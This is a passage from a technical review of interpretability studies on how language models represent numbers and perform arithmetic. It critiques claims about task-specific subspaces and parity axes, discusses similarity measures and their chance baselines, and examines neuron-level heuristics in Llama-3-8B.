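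Similar problems affect the other tasks. The arithmetic examples use 1 for multiplication and 0 for addition, because 1 × 3 and 0 + 3 both give 3. If the other sentences follow this pattern, addition and multiplication could separate because 0 and 1 have different representations. In the post-equal condition, the target also repeats a number that has just appeared, which may affect its activation. The parity sentences state the answer in their wording. A sentence about the set of odd numbers can include 3 but not 4, so a true sentence about 4 probably contains "even". The two numbers could then be grouped separately even if the model does not encode which numbers are odd.

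Averaging over five sentences should remove the effect of incidental words, but not the effect of words that all the sentences for a task share. If every multiplication sentence contains "product" or "times", the average still contains whatever those words add.

Research outside arithmetic has shown how large such effects can be. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined probes that supposedly detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers usually train these probes to tell benchmark questions from ordinary chat requests. Devbunova trained one on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then had another model rewrite ordinary requests in the style of a benchmark, for instance as multiple-choice questions. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests, but none of the conversational test prompts.

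Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of purpose and format, so that format no longer predicted the answer. The error on rewritten requests fell to 7.2%, and the probe recognised all the conversational tests. Those tests all came from one dataset, so the probe may have learned to recognise the dataset. Still, the original probe clearly failed. Hu and colleagues' design has the same weakness, because task and wording change together.

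Question format can affect a model's representations more than the concept being tested, even in the attention heads that matter most for performing the task. A *function vector* is the sum of the outputs of the attention heads that have the largest causal effect when a model infers a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, from examples. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) found that function vectors for open-ended questions group by concept, but those for multiple-choice questions all group together, whatever the concept. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports the same tendency in Llama 3.1 70B, where function vectors within one format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90. A different set of heads encoded the concept much more consistently across formats. A model can therefore represent a task in a general way in some heads and in a format-specific way in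 others, and an activation from the residual stream contains contributions from both.

### Controls that would separate task from wording

The neighbouring number and the relation word are easy to separate, because English allows either number to come first:

| | Smaller number before the target | Larger number before the target |
|---|---|---|
| "Bigger" | A number bigger than two is three | Four is bigger than three |
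| "Smaller" | Two is smaller than three | A number smaller than four is three |

The target is three in every sentence. A size effect that depends on the column would rule out the wording of the comparison as the cause, and one that depends on the row would rule out the neighbouring number. Researchers cannot use the table to separate the effect of the neighbouring number from that of the relation itself, because three is larger than two. For that, they would need sentences that mention both numbers without comparing them, such as "At two o'clock the three guests arrived". If the encoding of three in that sentence resembled its encoding in the greater-than sentences, the neighbouring number alone could explain the result.

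Greater-than sentences should also use numbers that are further apart. "A number bigger than two is seven" is a true comparison, but seven is not the successor of two. If greater-than and successor still resembled each other with such sentences, the case for shared logic would be much stronger.

Comparing a number across arithmetic tasks requires matching the operands. This is simple in the pre-equal condition, where "The sum of 2 and 3" and "The product of 2 and 3" differ in only one word. It is harder in the post-equal condition, because matching both the operands and the result requires $a + b = ab$, or equivalently $(a-1)(b-1) = 1$. The only whole-number solutions are 2 and 2, or 0 and 0.

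Researchers can avoid this problem by including false statements. "2 plus 3 is 5", "2 times 3 is 5", "2 plus 3 is 6" and "2 times 3 is 6" all have the same operands, and each operation appears once with each result. Each operation also appears in one true statement and one false one, so researchers can average over truth and examine the remaining difference between addition and multiplication.

That difference could still come from the words "plus" and "times". To check, one could train a classifier to distinguish sentences with "sum" from sentences with "product", then test it on sentences with "plus" and "times", or "added to" and "multiplied by". If it succeeded on wordings it wasn't trained on, the activations would have to contain something the different wordings share. Hu and colleagues have five sentences per task, which may be enough for a basic version of this test.

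Researchers could use nonsense words to measure how much separation a change of wording produces on its own. Numbers after "the blick of 2 and" and "the dax of 2 and" will probably form two groups as well, since the contexts differ. The separation between "sum" and "product" would have to exceed this baseline to be evidence about arithmetic. Researchers could then define "blick" at the start of the prompt, as a sum in some prompts and a product in others. The words right before the target would be identical, so any difference would have to come from the definition.

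### What mathematical training contributes

Hu and colleagues included Qwen2.5-Math to find out how mathematical training reshapes number representations. Their figures compare it with BERT, and they describe both models as representative of the broader trends. The two models differ in much more than mathematical training. BERT is much smaller, was trained on different text, and uses the context on both sides of each token. When it processes the first 3 in "The product of 1 and 3 is 3", it can already use the result, which may partly explain why its arithmetic tasks overlap.

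Comparing Qwen2.5 with Qwen2.5-Math would remove most of these differences. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the math model started from Qwen2.5's parameters and was trained further on over a trillion tokens of mathematical material. If the size effect for predecessor holds in Qwen2.5 but disappears in Qwen2.5-Math, the additional training must be responsible, because the architecture and starting parameters are the same.

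The comparison still could not show that learning mathematics was the cause. The additional material included code, encyclopedias, exam questions and many problems and answers written by an earlier Qwen model. Exam questions repeat standard phrases such as "the product of", so the model may have become better at distinguishing the phrases without representing the operations any differently. The model also received more training. A fair control would be a copy of Qwen2.5 trained on another trillion tokens of ordinary text.

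One pair of models is also a small sample, but Yang and colleagues trained mathematical versions of three Qwen2.5 models (1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters). Finding the same change in all three pairs would be much better evidence that the additional training alters how the model represents 1 to 9.

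## Do the tasks share one geometry in different subspaces?

Fairly good evidence supports Hu and colleagues' proposal that the numbers keep the same arrangement in every task. The evidence that each task places that arrangement along its own directions is much weaker, because differences in wording could produce the same results.

### Three ways to compare two tasks

*Subspace overlap* is the share of one task's variance that lies along the main directions of another. Let $v_{A,1}, \dots, v_{A,k}$ be the top $k$ principal components of task A, and let $X_B$ hold the activations for task B, one per row, minus their average. Then

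$$\text{Overlap}(A \leftarrow B) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{Var}(X_B\, v_{A,i})}{\text{Var}(X_B)}$$

The overlap is 1 if all of B's variance lies in A's subspace and 0 if none does. It can change when A and B are swapped, because B may vary only along A's main directions while A also varies along others.

*Procrustes disparity* is the mismatch that remains between two sets of points after the best shift, rotation and uniform scaling. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations for the same numbers in two tasks, it is

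$$M^2 = \min_{s,R,t} \lVert sXR + \mathbf{1}t^\top - Y \rVert_F^2$$

where $s$ is the scaling, $R$ the rotation (reflections count too) and $t$ the shift. The double bars stand for the sum of squared distances between matching points. Researchers usually rescale both sets to the same total spread first, so that the result lies between 0 and 1.

*SVCCA* (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) is a score of how well linear maps can match two sets of representations. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, introduced it to compare layers and networks. The first step reduces each set to its top $k$ principal components, giving $X'$ and $Y'$. The second step looks for a weighted sum of the components in $X'$ and a weighted sum of those in $Y'$ that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the average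 of these correlations:

$$\rho_i = \max_{a_i,\, b_i} \text{corr}(X'a_i,\ Y'b_i), \qquad \bar\rho = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\rho_i$$

A small example shows how the measures differ. Suppose task A stores a number's size in dimension 1 and its parity in dimension 2, with +1 for odd and −1 for even, and leaves dimensions 3 and 4 empty. The number 3 is then (3, 1, 0, 0) and 4 is (4, −1, 0, 0). The table compares task A with three other possible tasks, using the numbers 1 to 9 and keeping two components:

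| Second task | The number 3 | Overlap | Procrustes disparity | SVCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to dimensions 3 and 4 | (0, 0, 3, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shifted by a constant | (3, 1, 10, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Size shrunk to a tenth | (0.3, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.66 | 1 |

In the first two rows, the numbers form exactly the same shape as in task A, and a t-SNE plot would show two separate groups in both cases. We can tell only from the overlap whether the task has moved the shape into new directions or added the same vector to every number. Hu and colleagues' claim is true only if the task moves the shape into new directions.

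In the third row, the distances between numbers are very different. In task A, 3 is closer to 4 than to 9, but after the shrinking it is much closer to 9, because both are odd. The SVCCA score is still 1 because a linear map can stretch the size dimension back to its original length. This flexibility is a serious drawback when the question is about the order and spacing of numbers, though *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) presents it as an advantage because it lets the method find shared structure in representations that look different.

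### What Hu and colleagues found

In Qwen2.5-Math, the overlap between most pairs of tasks was below 0.2. The main exceptions were related tasks such as successor and predecessor, at 0.36–0.42. SVCCA scores were mostly 0.80–0.90, but lower for parity and primality. The average Procrustes disparity across models was about 0.010, and rose to between 0.077 and 0.273 when Hu and colleagues shuffled the identities of the numbers.

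These results resemble the first row of the table, with low overlap, low disparity and high SVCCA. Hu and colleagues conclude that the tasks occupy separate subspaces and that mostly linear transformations connect them. However, each score needs a baseline, and they report one only for the Procrustes disparity.

### The shared arrangement

A low disparity means little by itself when there are only nine points in thousands of dimensions. The four corners of a regular tetrahedron are all the same distance apart, so after any relabeling, a rotation or reflection can put every label back in place. Nine unrelated random points in a very large space are also nearly the same distance apart, so they match almost any other such set.

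Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) confirmed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that Procrustes scores for unrelated data improve as representations get wider. They recommend comparing every similarity score with the scores from shuffled data. Hu and colleagues did this for the disparity, and the values for shuffled data were roughly 8 to 27 times as large as the average for unshuffled data. This is good evidence that the numbers are arranged similarly in different tasks.

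The shuffle cannot show which properties of the numbers produce the match, because it breaks up their order, their parity and any other feature that the tasks share. One way to separate these would be to shuffle only within the odd numbers and within the even numbers. If the disparity still rose sharply, parity alone could not explain the match.

The shared arrangement may also come from the tokens themselves. Because the layers only add to a token's starting vector, some of the original arrangement should remain in any context, including one with no numerical task. Hu and colleagues could test this with the Wikipedia fragments where they inserted numbers at random. If the arrangement of numbers in those fragments matched the one in the multiplication sentences as well as the one in the successor sentences does, it would be a general property of the numbers. That result would fit a shared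 geometry but would not require any transformation between tasks.

### Why is the overlap so low?

An overlap of 0.2 is low compared with 1 but far above chance. If B's variance were spread evenly over all $d$ dimensions, a random $k$-dimensional subspace would capture $k/d$ of it on average. Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 values at each position, so 20 components would capture about 0.006. Real activations concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so the true chance level is higher, but nobody has measured it for these sentences.

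The highest overlap one could reasonably expect is also unknown. Hu and colleagues used activations from individual sentences instead of averages for this analysis, so a task's main components reflect differences between its sentences as well as between numbers. For example, two quantity sentences may differ in their objects, their length and the position of the number.

Suppose a network encodes magnitude along the same direction in two tasks, and that this direction accounts for 15% of the variance in each. The other 85% comes from differences between sentences and lies along different directions in the two tasks. The overlap would be 0.15, even though the magnitude encoding is identical.

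The exception, successor and predecessor, also fits this explanation. The two functions are related, but their example sentences also have nearly the same wording. If those sentences vary in similar ways, the two tasks should share more variance than, say, quantity and multiplication, regardless of how the model represents the functions.

As a simple control, researchers could compare a task with itself by finding the main components from two or three of the quantity sentences and measuring their overlap with the rest. If this overlap were also about 0.2, the low overlap between tasks would not be evidence of task-specific subspaces. If it were 0.8, wording within a task could explain little of the difference. Averaging over sentences before calculating the overlap would also help, because it removes most of the variation within a task. The constant vector that remains does not affect the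 overlap.

### How high should SVCCA be by chance?

SVCCA finds the best match between two sets of data, so it gives positive scores even for unrelated data. The size of these scores depends on the number of components and samples. Most tasks should have 45 activations, one for each of nine numbers in each of five sentences. Hu and colleagues set the number of components to the average needed to explain 95% of the variance in a task, but they do not report that number or a shuffled baseline for SVCCA.

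*Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Bykhovskaya and Gorin, 2024), a review of the method, describes it geometrically. A component assigns one value to each of the $n$ samples, so it is a vector with $n$ entries. Subtracting the average of those entries leaves the vector in a space of $n-1$ dimensions. Each task's $k$ components span a $k$-dimensional subspace of that space. The canonical correlations are the cosines of the angles between the two tasks' subspaces.

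For unrelated data, the two subspaces point in random directions relative to each other. A random vector of length 1 has an average squared length of $k/(n-1)$ after projection onto a $k$-dimensional subspace, because each of the $n-1$ dimensions carries an equal share. Averaging over the $k$ directions of the other subspace gives

$$\text{expected mean of } \rho_i^2 = \frac{k}{n-1}$$

With 45 samples, this is 20/44 = 0.45 for 20 components and 30/44 = 0.68 for 30. SVCCA gives a higher average because it uses the correlations rather than their squares, and squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller. A standard approximation for large random subspaces gives an average of about 0.60 for 20 components and 0.76 for 30.

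Two 30-dimensional subspaces of a 44-dimensional space must share at least 30 + 30 − 44 = 16 dimensions, so with 30 components, at least 16 of the 30 correlations equal 1 whatever the data. *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* (2016) warns that in such cases the correlations can be "extremely misleading". In one of its examples, each side has 20 dimensions, only three of which are truly correlated. Even with 200 samples, the remaining correlations were far from their true values, and inspecting them did not reveal how many were real.

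Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that this problem is more general. Any measure unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same result for every representation with at least as many dimensions as data points. SVCCA avoids this extreme case by discarding components, and Gröger and colleagues found that this is why its scores barely depend on a network's width. But they kept a small, fixed number of components and had at least 128 samples. A threshold of 95% of the variance could easily leave 20 or 30 components for 45 samples.

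Reported scores of 0.80–0.90 are above 0.60 and 0.76, so the tasks are probably related. This is expected because every task contains the same nine numbers.

### Nine numbers and five sentences

The way the activations are grouped makes the problem worse, because canonical correlation needs paired samples and no particular quantity sentence corresponds to a particular multiplication sentence. For each of the nine numbers, the natural choice is to pair the first sentence of one task with the first sentence of the other, the second with the second, and so on.

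Suppose an activation is the sum of a vector for the number, a vector for the sentence and some unrelated variation. Once the average is subtracted, patterns over the 45 samples that depend only on the number span eight dimensions, because there are nine numbers. Patterns that depend only on the sentence span four. These spaces are the same for both tasks because the samples are in the same order. If each task's components capture all 12 dimensions cleanly, 12 of the canonical correlations equal 1. This requires only that both tasks distinguish the numbers and the sentences.

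The table shows the expected scores for random data and for this grouped data, assuming that the remaining components are unrelated:

| Components | Mean squared correlation, random data | SVCCA, random data | SVCCA, grouped data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 30 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The scores in the last column are close to the 0.80–0.90 that Hu and colleagues report, although the example assumes nothing about the order or spacing of the numbers. The example is idealized, and the components of a real model probably don't capture some of the fainter differences between numbers. Still, the example shows that the design of the experiment can produce scores in this range.

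Shuffling the number labels would not change the SVCCA result in this ideal case. A linear map plus a shift can turn any triangle into any other, with the corners in any order. It can likewise turn nine points that span eight dimensions into any other nine such points. If one task swapped the positions of 2 and 9, SVCCA would still find a perfect match for the numbers, but the Procrustes disparity would generally rise.

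The wording of the parity and primality sentences probably has to change with the number. This adds variation that the quantity and successor sentences lack, which lowers the average correlation. That is a simpler explanation for the two tasks' lower scores than Hu and colleagues' suggestion that more complex tasks have additional, possibly non-linear, structure. A low score also cannot distinguish a non-linear relationship from no relationship.

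### Better tests of a shared geometry

Gröger and colleagues propose a general correction. Researchers shuffle the samples of one representation at least 200 times, find the score that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed, and rescale so that this threshold becomes zero. If the threshold were 0.80, a score of 0.85 would become (0.85 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.25. The shuffles have to keep grouped samples together, which here means moving all five sentences for a number as a unit.

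This correction would help only if SVCCA used far fewer components. Researchers could average each number over its sentences and keep two components per task. Unrelated data would then have an expected mean squared correlation of 2/8 = 0.25. If the tasks shared an order, shuffling the numbers would usually lower the score.

They could also test the linear maps on numbers not used to fit them. For example, they could fit a map from quantity to multiplication activations using eight of the numbers, then use it to predict the multiplication activations for the ninth. With so many dimensions, a map can fit the eight numbers perfectly even if the tasks share nothing. An accurate prediction for the ninth would be evidence that a simple transformation connects the tasks, especially if the predictions were much worse with shuffled labels.

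Using a different similarity score instead of SVCCA would still require a baseline. Kornblith and colleagues recommend centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of samples in one representation with those in the other. Unlike SVCCA, CKA is sensitive to stretching, so it would detect the change in the third row of the first table. But Gröger and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of samples that share even a weak signal, CKA can approach 1 as the number of dimensions grows. With 45 samples and 3,584 dimensions, an uncorrected CKA score would probably be high for almost any pair of tasks.

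Measures based on neighbours are less sensitive to width. One such measure, mutual nearest neighbours, is the average share of each point's nearest neighbours that are the same in both representations. For nine numbers with two neighbours each, the chance level is 2/8 = 0.25. If tasks preserve the order of the numbers, 5 should usually have 4 and 6 as its nearest neighbours in all of them.

Gröger and colleagues also applied their correction to the broader claim that networks converge on a shared representation as they grow. They compared 204 pairs of language and vision models. The correction reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models from 0.89 to 0.39 for a Procrustes score (on a smaller set of pairs), but only from 0.85 to 0.84 for mutual nearest neighbours. Better language models therefore seem to be more similar to vision models in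 which inputs they place close together, but there is much less evidence that they are more similar in the distances between inputs.

### Could a constant shift explain everything?

All three results could arise even if Qwen2.5-Math used the same directions for numbers in every task. Suppose each task adds a constant vector to all its activations, and each sentence adds its own vector. Averaging over sentences would leave nine points arranged the same way in every task, so the Procrustes disparity would be low. The individual sentences would still vary along different directions in each task, so the overlap would also be low. The SVCCA scores would be about 0.8 because the numbers and sentences are grouped the same way.

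The direct way to decide between this explanation and Hu and colleagues' is to find the magnitude direction in each task and compare them. A simple estimate for task A is

$$w_A = \sum_{n=1}^{9} (n-5)\,\bar{x}_{A,n}$$

where $\bar{x}_{A,n}$ is the average activation for the number $n$. The weights run from −4 to 4 and add up to zero, so a vector that is the same for all nine numbers cancels out. This removes the effect of the task's constant vector, as well as that of each sentence if every sentence appears with every number. In the first toy example, the magnitude directions of task A and the moved task have a cosine similarity of 0, while those of task A and the shifted task have a cosine similarity of 1. Parity has no effect because it also cancels out.

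El-Shangiti and colleagues used a related method, partial least squares regression, to find the subspaces that encode facts such as birth years. Its first step chooses the direction that varies most closely with the quantity of interest, which is the same weighted sum when there is only one quantity. Unlike principal components, this direction does not depend on how much of the variance size accounts for.

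The comparison needs an upper limit, which researchers could get by calculating the magnitude direction twice for the same task, using different sentences each time. If these two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.7, then 0.65 between tasks would suggest that the tasks share nearly the same direction. A value of 0.1 would support separate subspaces. Intermediate values would suggest that the tasks share part of the encoding and each add a part of their own.

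Another test is to train a linear probe to predict the number in quantity sentences and apply it to multiplication sentences. If the two tasks' representations differed only by a constant shift, the probe's predictions would all be wrong by the same amount. If multiplication sentences encoded the number along an orthogonal direction, the predictions would hardly change with the number. For greater-than and successor, the sentences would also need to vary the other number independently of the target, because the two rise together in the published examples.

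### Are size and parity at right angles?

Hu and colleagues also examined how Qwen2.5-Math encodes different properties of a number within one task. They found a magnitude axis by linear regression and a parity axis by taking the difference between the average activations for odd and even numbers. The angle between the two axes was 88.8°. A primality axis, found the same way from prime and composite numbers, was at 68.8° to the magnitude axis. They conclude that parity is independent of size, whereas primality is partly tied to it.

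These angles depend heavily on the choice of numbers. The odd numbers from 1 to 9 have an average of 5, and so do the even numbers. Suppose the regression predicts a number from its activation $x$ as $w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ is the magnitude axis. The difference between the average predictions for even and odd numbers is then

$$w \cdot (\mu_{\text{even}} - \mu_{\text{odd}})$$

where $\mu_{\text{even}}$ and $\mu_{\text{odd}}$ are the two average activations. If the predictions are accurate and each number appears equally often, this must equal 5 − 5 = 0. The two axes are therefore at right angles, even if the model does not encode parity at all. An accurate fit is easy to achieve because there are thousands of dimensions and at most about 90 activations (nine numbers in five sentences and two formats).

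Dividing the numbers into two meaningless groups with the same average would also produce an axis between the groups at about 90° to the magnitude axis. For example, 1, 2, 5, 8 and 9 average 5, and so do 3, 4, 6 and 7.

Even without this effect, two unrelated directions should be nearly perpendicular. In 3,584 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.017, which corresponds to a deviation of about 1° from a right angle, so an angle of 88.8° is ordinary.

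The regression could instead predict activations from numbers. The magnitude axis would then be the average change in activation from one number to the next, and the argument about accurate predictions would no longer apply. But a magnitude encoding that changes steadily would still contribute nothing to the difference between odd and even numbers, and that difference would be roughly orthogonal to the magnitude axis if it were unrelated to size.

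For primality, the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7 average 4.25, while the composites 4, 6, 8 and 9 average 6.75. Hu and colleagues recognise that composites become more common among larger numbers. If predictions are accurate, $w \cdot (\mu_{\text{composite}} - \mu_{\text{prime}})$ must be 2.5, so the angle is less than 90° whatever the model represents. Dividing the numbers into 2, 4, 5 and 6 against 3, 7, 8 and 9 gives the same averages and would also produce a tilted axis. The tilt is therefore compatible with a primality direction exactly at right angles to size.

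The plots that show separate groups along the parity and primality axes are weak evidence too. In a space with so many dimensions, the axis between the averages of two groups will usually separate the points used to compute those averages, even if the groups are arbitrary. A stronger test would use numbers that weren't used to find the axis.

Qwen2.5-Math probably encodes parity, since Fu and colleagues found that linear classifiers could recover it almost perfectly from a wide range of language models. The evidence that the primality axis represents primality is weaker. Three of the four primes are odd and three of the four composites are even, so a model that encoded only size and parity would partly separate the two groups.

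Larger numbers would let researchers separate these properties. For example, 17, 23 and 41 are prime, while 21, 27 and 33 are composite. Both groups average 27, contain only odd numbers and have the same last digits (1, 3 and 7). With enough groups like these, researchers could test whether an axis found using some of the numbers also separates primes from composites among the others.

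## Do addition and multiplication use different neurons?

Llama-3-8B uses many of the same neurons for different arithmetic operations. On average, about 70% of the neurons most important for one operation are also among the most important for another. The experiments intervened on the model, so this overlap is evidence about how it calculates.

### From the operands to the answer

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to trace how Llama-3-8B and three other models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced activations with those from unrelated prompts such as "21 + 17 =". Llama-3-8B has a single token for each number involved, so it must produce the whole answer in one step.

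The first MLP adds information to the representation of each number. For instance, one of its neurons fires for numbers above 100 and another for numbers that end in 8. Three attention heads then copy information to the "=" position, one from the first number, one from the operator and one from the second number. From about layer 16 of 32, the MLPs at that position raise the score of the correct answer. A circuit made of the MLPs and a few attention heads kept 96% of the model's performance when average activations replaced those of all other components.

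The operation affects this process at a late stage. The operator comes after the first number, so only the second number could carry information about it. But the circuit worked just as well when Nikankin and colleagues stopped earlier positions from passing information to the positions that the three heads read. The model can therefore keep addition and multiplication separate without representing the operands differently for each. The separation that Hu and colleagues found at number tokens may play no part in calculations like these.

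The operations share some of their attention heads, including the three that copy the numbers and the operator. Addition, subtraction and division each need six heads, while multiplication needs 20. Those 20 include four of addition's six and all of subtraction's, but 12 are used only for multiplication.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues found that individual neurons in the later MLPs respond to simple patterns in the operands or the result, and that many of these responses combine to produce the answer. They call this a "bag of heuristics", and it doesn't resemble column addition. The main types are *range* heuristics, for numbers within an interval, *modulo* heuristics, for numbers with a certain remainder, and *pattern* heuristics, for numbers with certain digits.

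Four of the neurons they found for addition show what this means for 132 + 122 = 254:

| Neuron | Responds most when | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, no. 10226 | the operands are at most 100 | weak |
| Layer 17, no. 1463 | both operands leave 2 after division by 5 | strong |
| Layer 31, no. 2919 | the result has 6 as its tens digit, especially if it ends in 64 | weak |
| Layer 31, no. 9208 | the result is between 240 and 270 | strong |

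The last neuron directly raises the scores of numbers around 254. The layer 17 neuron's output is probably information for later layers, not a proposed answer. If both operands leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, their sum leaves a remainder of 4 and so ends in 4 or 9, but the neuron mostly promotes numbers that end in 2.

Between 240 and 270, only six numbers end in 4 or 9: 244, 249, 254, 259, 264 and 269. A neuron for results with 5 as the tens digit would boost 254 and 259, and one for even results would boost 254 more than 259. The model answers 254 because it gets the largest total boost, so no neuron has to calculate the sum.

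Nikankin and colleagues tested this account by ablation. Removing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy on other problems by less. The model kept most of its accuracy because it uses several heuristics for each problem. Removing neurons from all the heuristics relevant to a problem lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number from irrelevant heuristics.

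They could assign 91% of the important neurons to at least one heuristic. But they tried a large number of ranges, remainders and digit patterns, and a neuron had to match only 60% of the problems that a heuristic predicted. Both choices made matches easier to find, so the ablations are better evidence.

### How much do the operations share?

For each operation, Nikankin and colleagues ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer. The top 200 in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, were enough to preserve most of the model's performance. They measured performance as the correct answer's score divided by the highest score, which is less strict than accuracy. If the correct answer scores 19 and a wrong one scores 20, the model answers incorrectly but still gets 0.95.

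They report that roughly 45% of each operation's important neurons are unique to it, but their own overlap figure implies less separation. Each operation has a list of 3,200 neurons (200 in each of 16 layers). For an average pair of operations, the number of neurons on both lists was 54% of the number on either list. If $x$ is the number on both, then

$$\frac{x}{3200 + 3200 - x} = 0.54, \qquad x \approx 2240$$

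The two lists therefore share about 70% of their neurons, compared with about 1.5% for random lists. About 30% of one operation's neurons are missing from another's list, so at most about 30% can be missing from all three other lists. The 45% probably comes from subtracting 54% from 100%, which gives the share of neurons in the combined list that appear in only one of the two lists.

Even the 30% may overstate the difference, because neurons ranked near 200th could easily drop off the list with a different sample of problems. Ranking the addition neurons twice, with different sums each time, would show how much of the 30% is noise.

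However, the 70% may overstate how much of the calculation the operations share. The replacement prompts used different numbers from the originals, so a neuron that only represents the second operand would rank highly for every operation. Patching between "16 + 16 =" and "16 × 16 =" would avoid this, because only the operator changes. Researchers could then ablate the neurons that are important only for addition and check whether the model can still multiply, then ablate those important only for multiplication and check whether it can still add. This would test for the double dissociation that Saha and colleagues looked for in smaller networks.

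### Different formats, same neurons

If the neurons are specific to an operation rather than its notation, they should also matter when the same problem is written in another form. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested this in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), using three Llama-3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They wrote each problem in symbols, as a word problem and as Python code, then ranked the neurons separately for each format and operation.

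The highest-ranked neurons overlapped considerably between formats. The overlap was greatest for the top 50–100 in each layer and fell as the lists grew longer, so the choice of lower-ranked neurons depends more on the format. This is another reason to be cautious about differences between the top 200 neurons for addition and multiplication.

Ablating the shared neurons sharply reduced performance, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect. Naganna and colleagues then took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% of those in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

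They conclude that most of these failures come from the wrong activations in a shared circuit, not from using a different circuit. But the model had already found the answer in the successful run, and many of the neurons whose activations were copied respond to the result. Copying them may therefore supply the answer instead of repairing the calculation. This is good evidence that the model expresses answers the same way across formats, but weaker evidence that it calculates them the same way.

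The neurons' roles were also fairly consistent across formats, especially in addition. In Llama-3-8B, the heuristics assigned to the same neuron in two formats had an agreement score of 0.70 for addition and 0.76 for multiplication, on a scale from 0 to 1. Shuffling the labels lowered the scores to 0.32 for addition and 0.57 for multiplication, so much of the agreement for multiplication could be chance.

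These results concern formats, not operations. Llama-3-8B had 784 shared neurons for addition and 733 for multiplication. The most useful next step would be to count how many neurons appear in both groups.

### A common code for answers

Naganna and colleagues also tested whether models represent answers in the same way across operations. For each format, they trained linear probes on all four operations together to read the answer from the last position. In Llama-3-8B, with about 990 possible answers, the probes reached 92% accuracy for symbols, 93% for word problems and 97% for code. Each probe has one direction per answer, so it must use the same direction to identify 144 as the answer to both 100 + 44 and 12 × 12.

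The direction a probe reads need not be one the model uses. Suppose the model encoded 144 along (1, 0) when it adds and along (0, 1) when it multiplies. A probe that read along (1, 1) would output 1 in both cases, which would look like evidence of a common code. Training the probe only on sums and testing it on products would rule this out.

Some common encoding must exist near the end of the model, because a transformer scores the token "144" by comparing the final activation with the same fixed vector for every operation. The probes were most accurate at layer 29, where the model may just be preparing its output. A common encoding at layer 19, where the probes' accuracy first passed 50%, would be more informative.

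If addition and multiplication use the same code for numbers, they can express their answers through the same mechanisms and need different ones only to select the answer. For example, a neuron that promotes numbers from 240 to 270 is useful for both 132 + 122 and 16 × 16. But it should be active for 16 × 16 and inactive for 16 + 16, so its input must depend on the operation. Addition and multiplication can therefore use the same neuron but rely on different earlier neurons to activate it.

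The puzzle about the number 3 also applies to answers. A shared code would represent 144 the same way whether it is a sum or a product, while the partly separate neurons would handle the computation specific to each operation. Finding both would suggest that addition and multiplication are distinct processes that produce answers in the same format. Neither finding would be enough alone, since a single mechanism for all arithmetic could also produce a shared code, and unrelated skills could also use separate neurons. The evidence for both is still incomplete, because nobody has tested the probes across operations or shown that the unshared neurons matter for only one operation.

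### One circuit for each digit?

The heuristics may be more organised than the word "bag" suggests. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found groups of neurons in Llama-3-8B and other models, where each group controls one digit of the answer. For each digit position, they looked for neurons whose activation depends mainly on the two digits there. In 347 + 231, for example, a units neuron should respond mainly to the 7 and the 1.

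They then copied each group's activations from one sum to another. For example, copying the units group's activations from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 should change the answer from 578 to 573. In Llama-3-8B, the answer changed exactly as intended 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. The rates were lower in the 70-billion-parameter version, at 24%, 15% and 33.5%. When copying changed the answer, it seldom affected the other digits. Each group is therefore fairly specific to its digit but doesn't fully control it.

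Carrying seems to depend on something other than the units group. Baeumel and colleagues copied the units group from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 carries a 1, into 347 + 231, which equals 578. If the group also handled the carry, the model should have answered 582. The intervention favoured 572, which has the new units digit but no carry.

The digit groups and the heuristics could be two descriptions of the same neurons. A neuron that responds to results from 900 to 999 also responds to results with 9 in the hundreds place, and one that responds to results that leave 4 after division by 5 responds to results ending in 4 or 9. Baeumel and colleagues found both kinds of neuron in the expected digit groups, although they examined only a small sample by eye. The digit groups are far larger than the lists of 200, and for addition in Llama-3-8B they include about 60% of the neurons in the relevant layers.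 The difference in size is partly due to method, because many neurons can respond to a digit without having much effect on the answer.

Addition and subtraction appear much more separate by this method. Their top 100 neurons in each layer overlapped by an average of 19% for units, 9% for tens and 20% for hundreds. These figures are probably too low. In layer 20, the units lists share seven neurons whether the cutoff is 50 or 1,000. Two random lists of 1,000 would share about 70, since the layer has roughly 14,000 neurons. The longer lists were therefore probably never full, and dividing by their nominal length understates the overlap. The tens lists show signs of the same problem even at 100 neurons.

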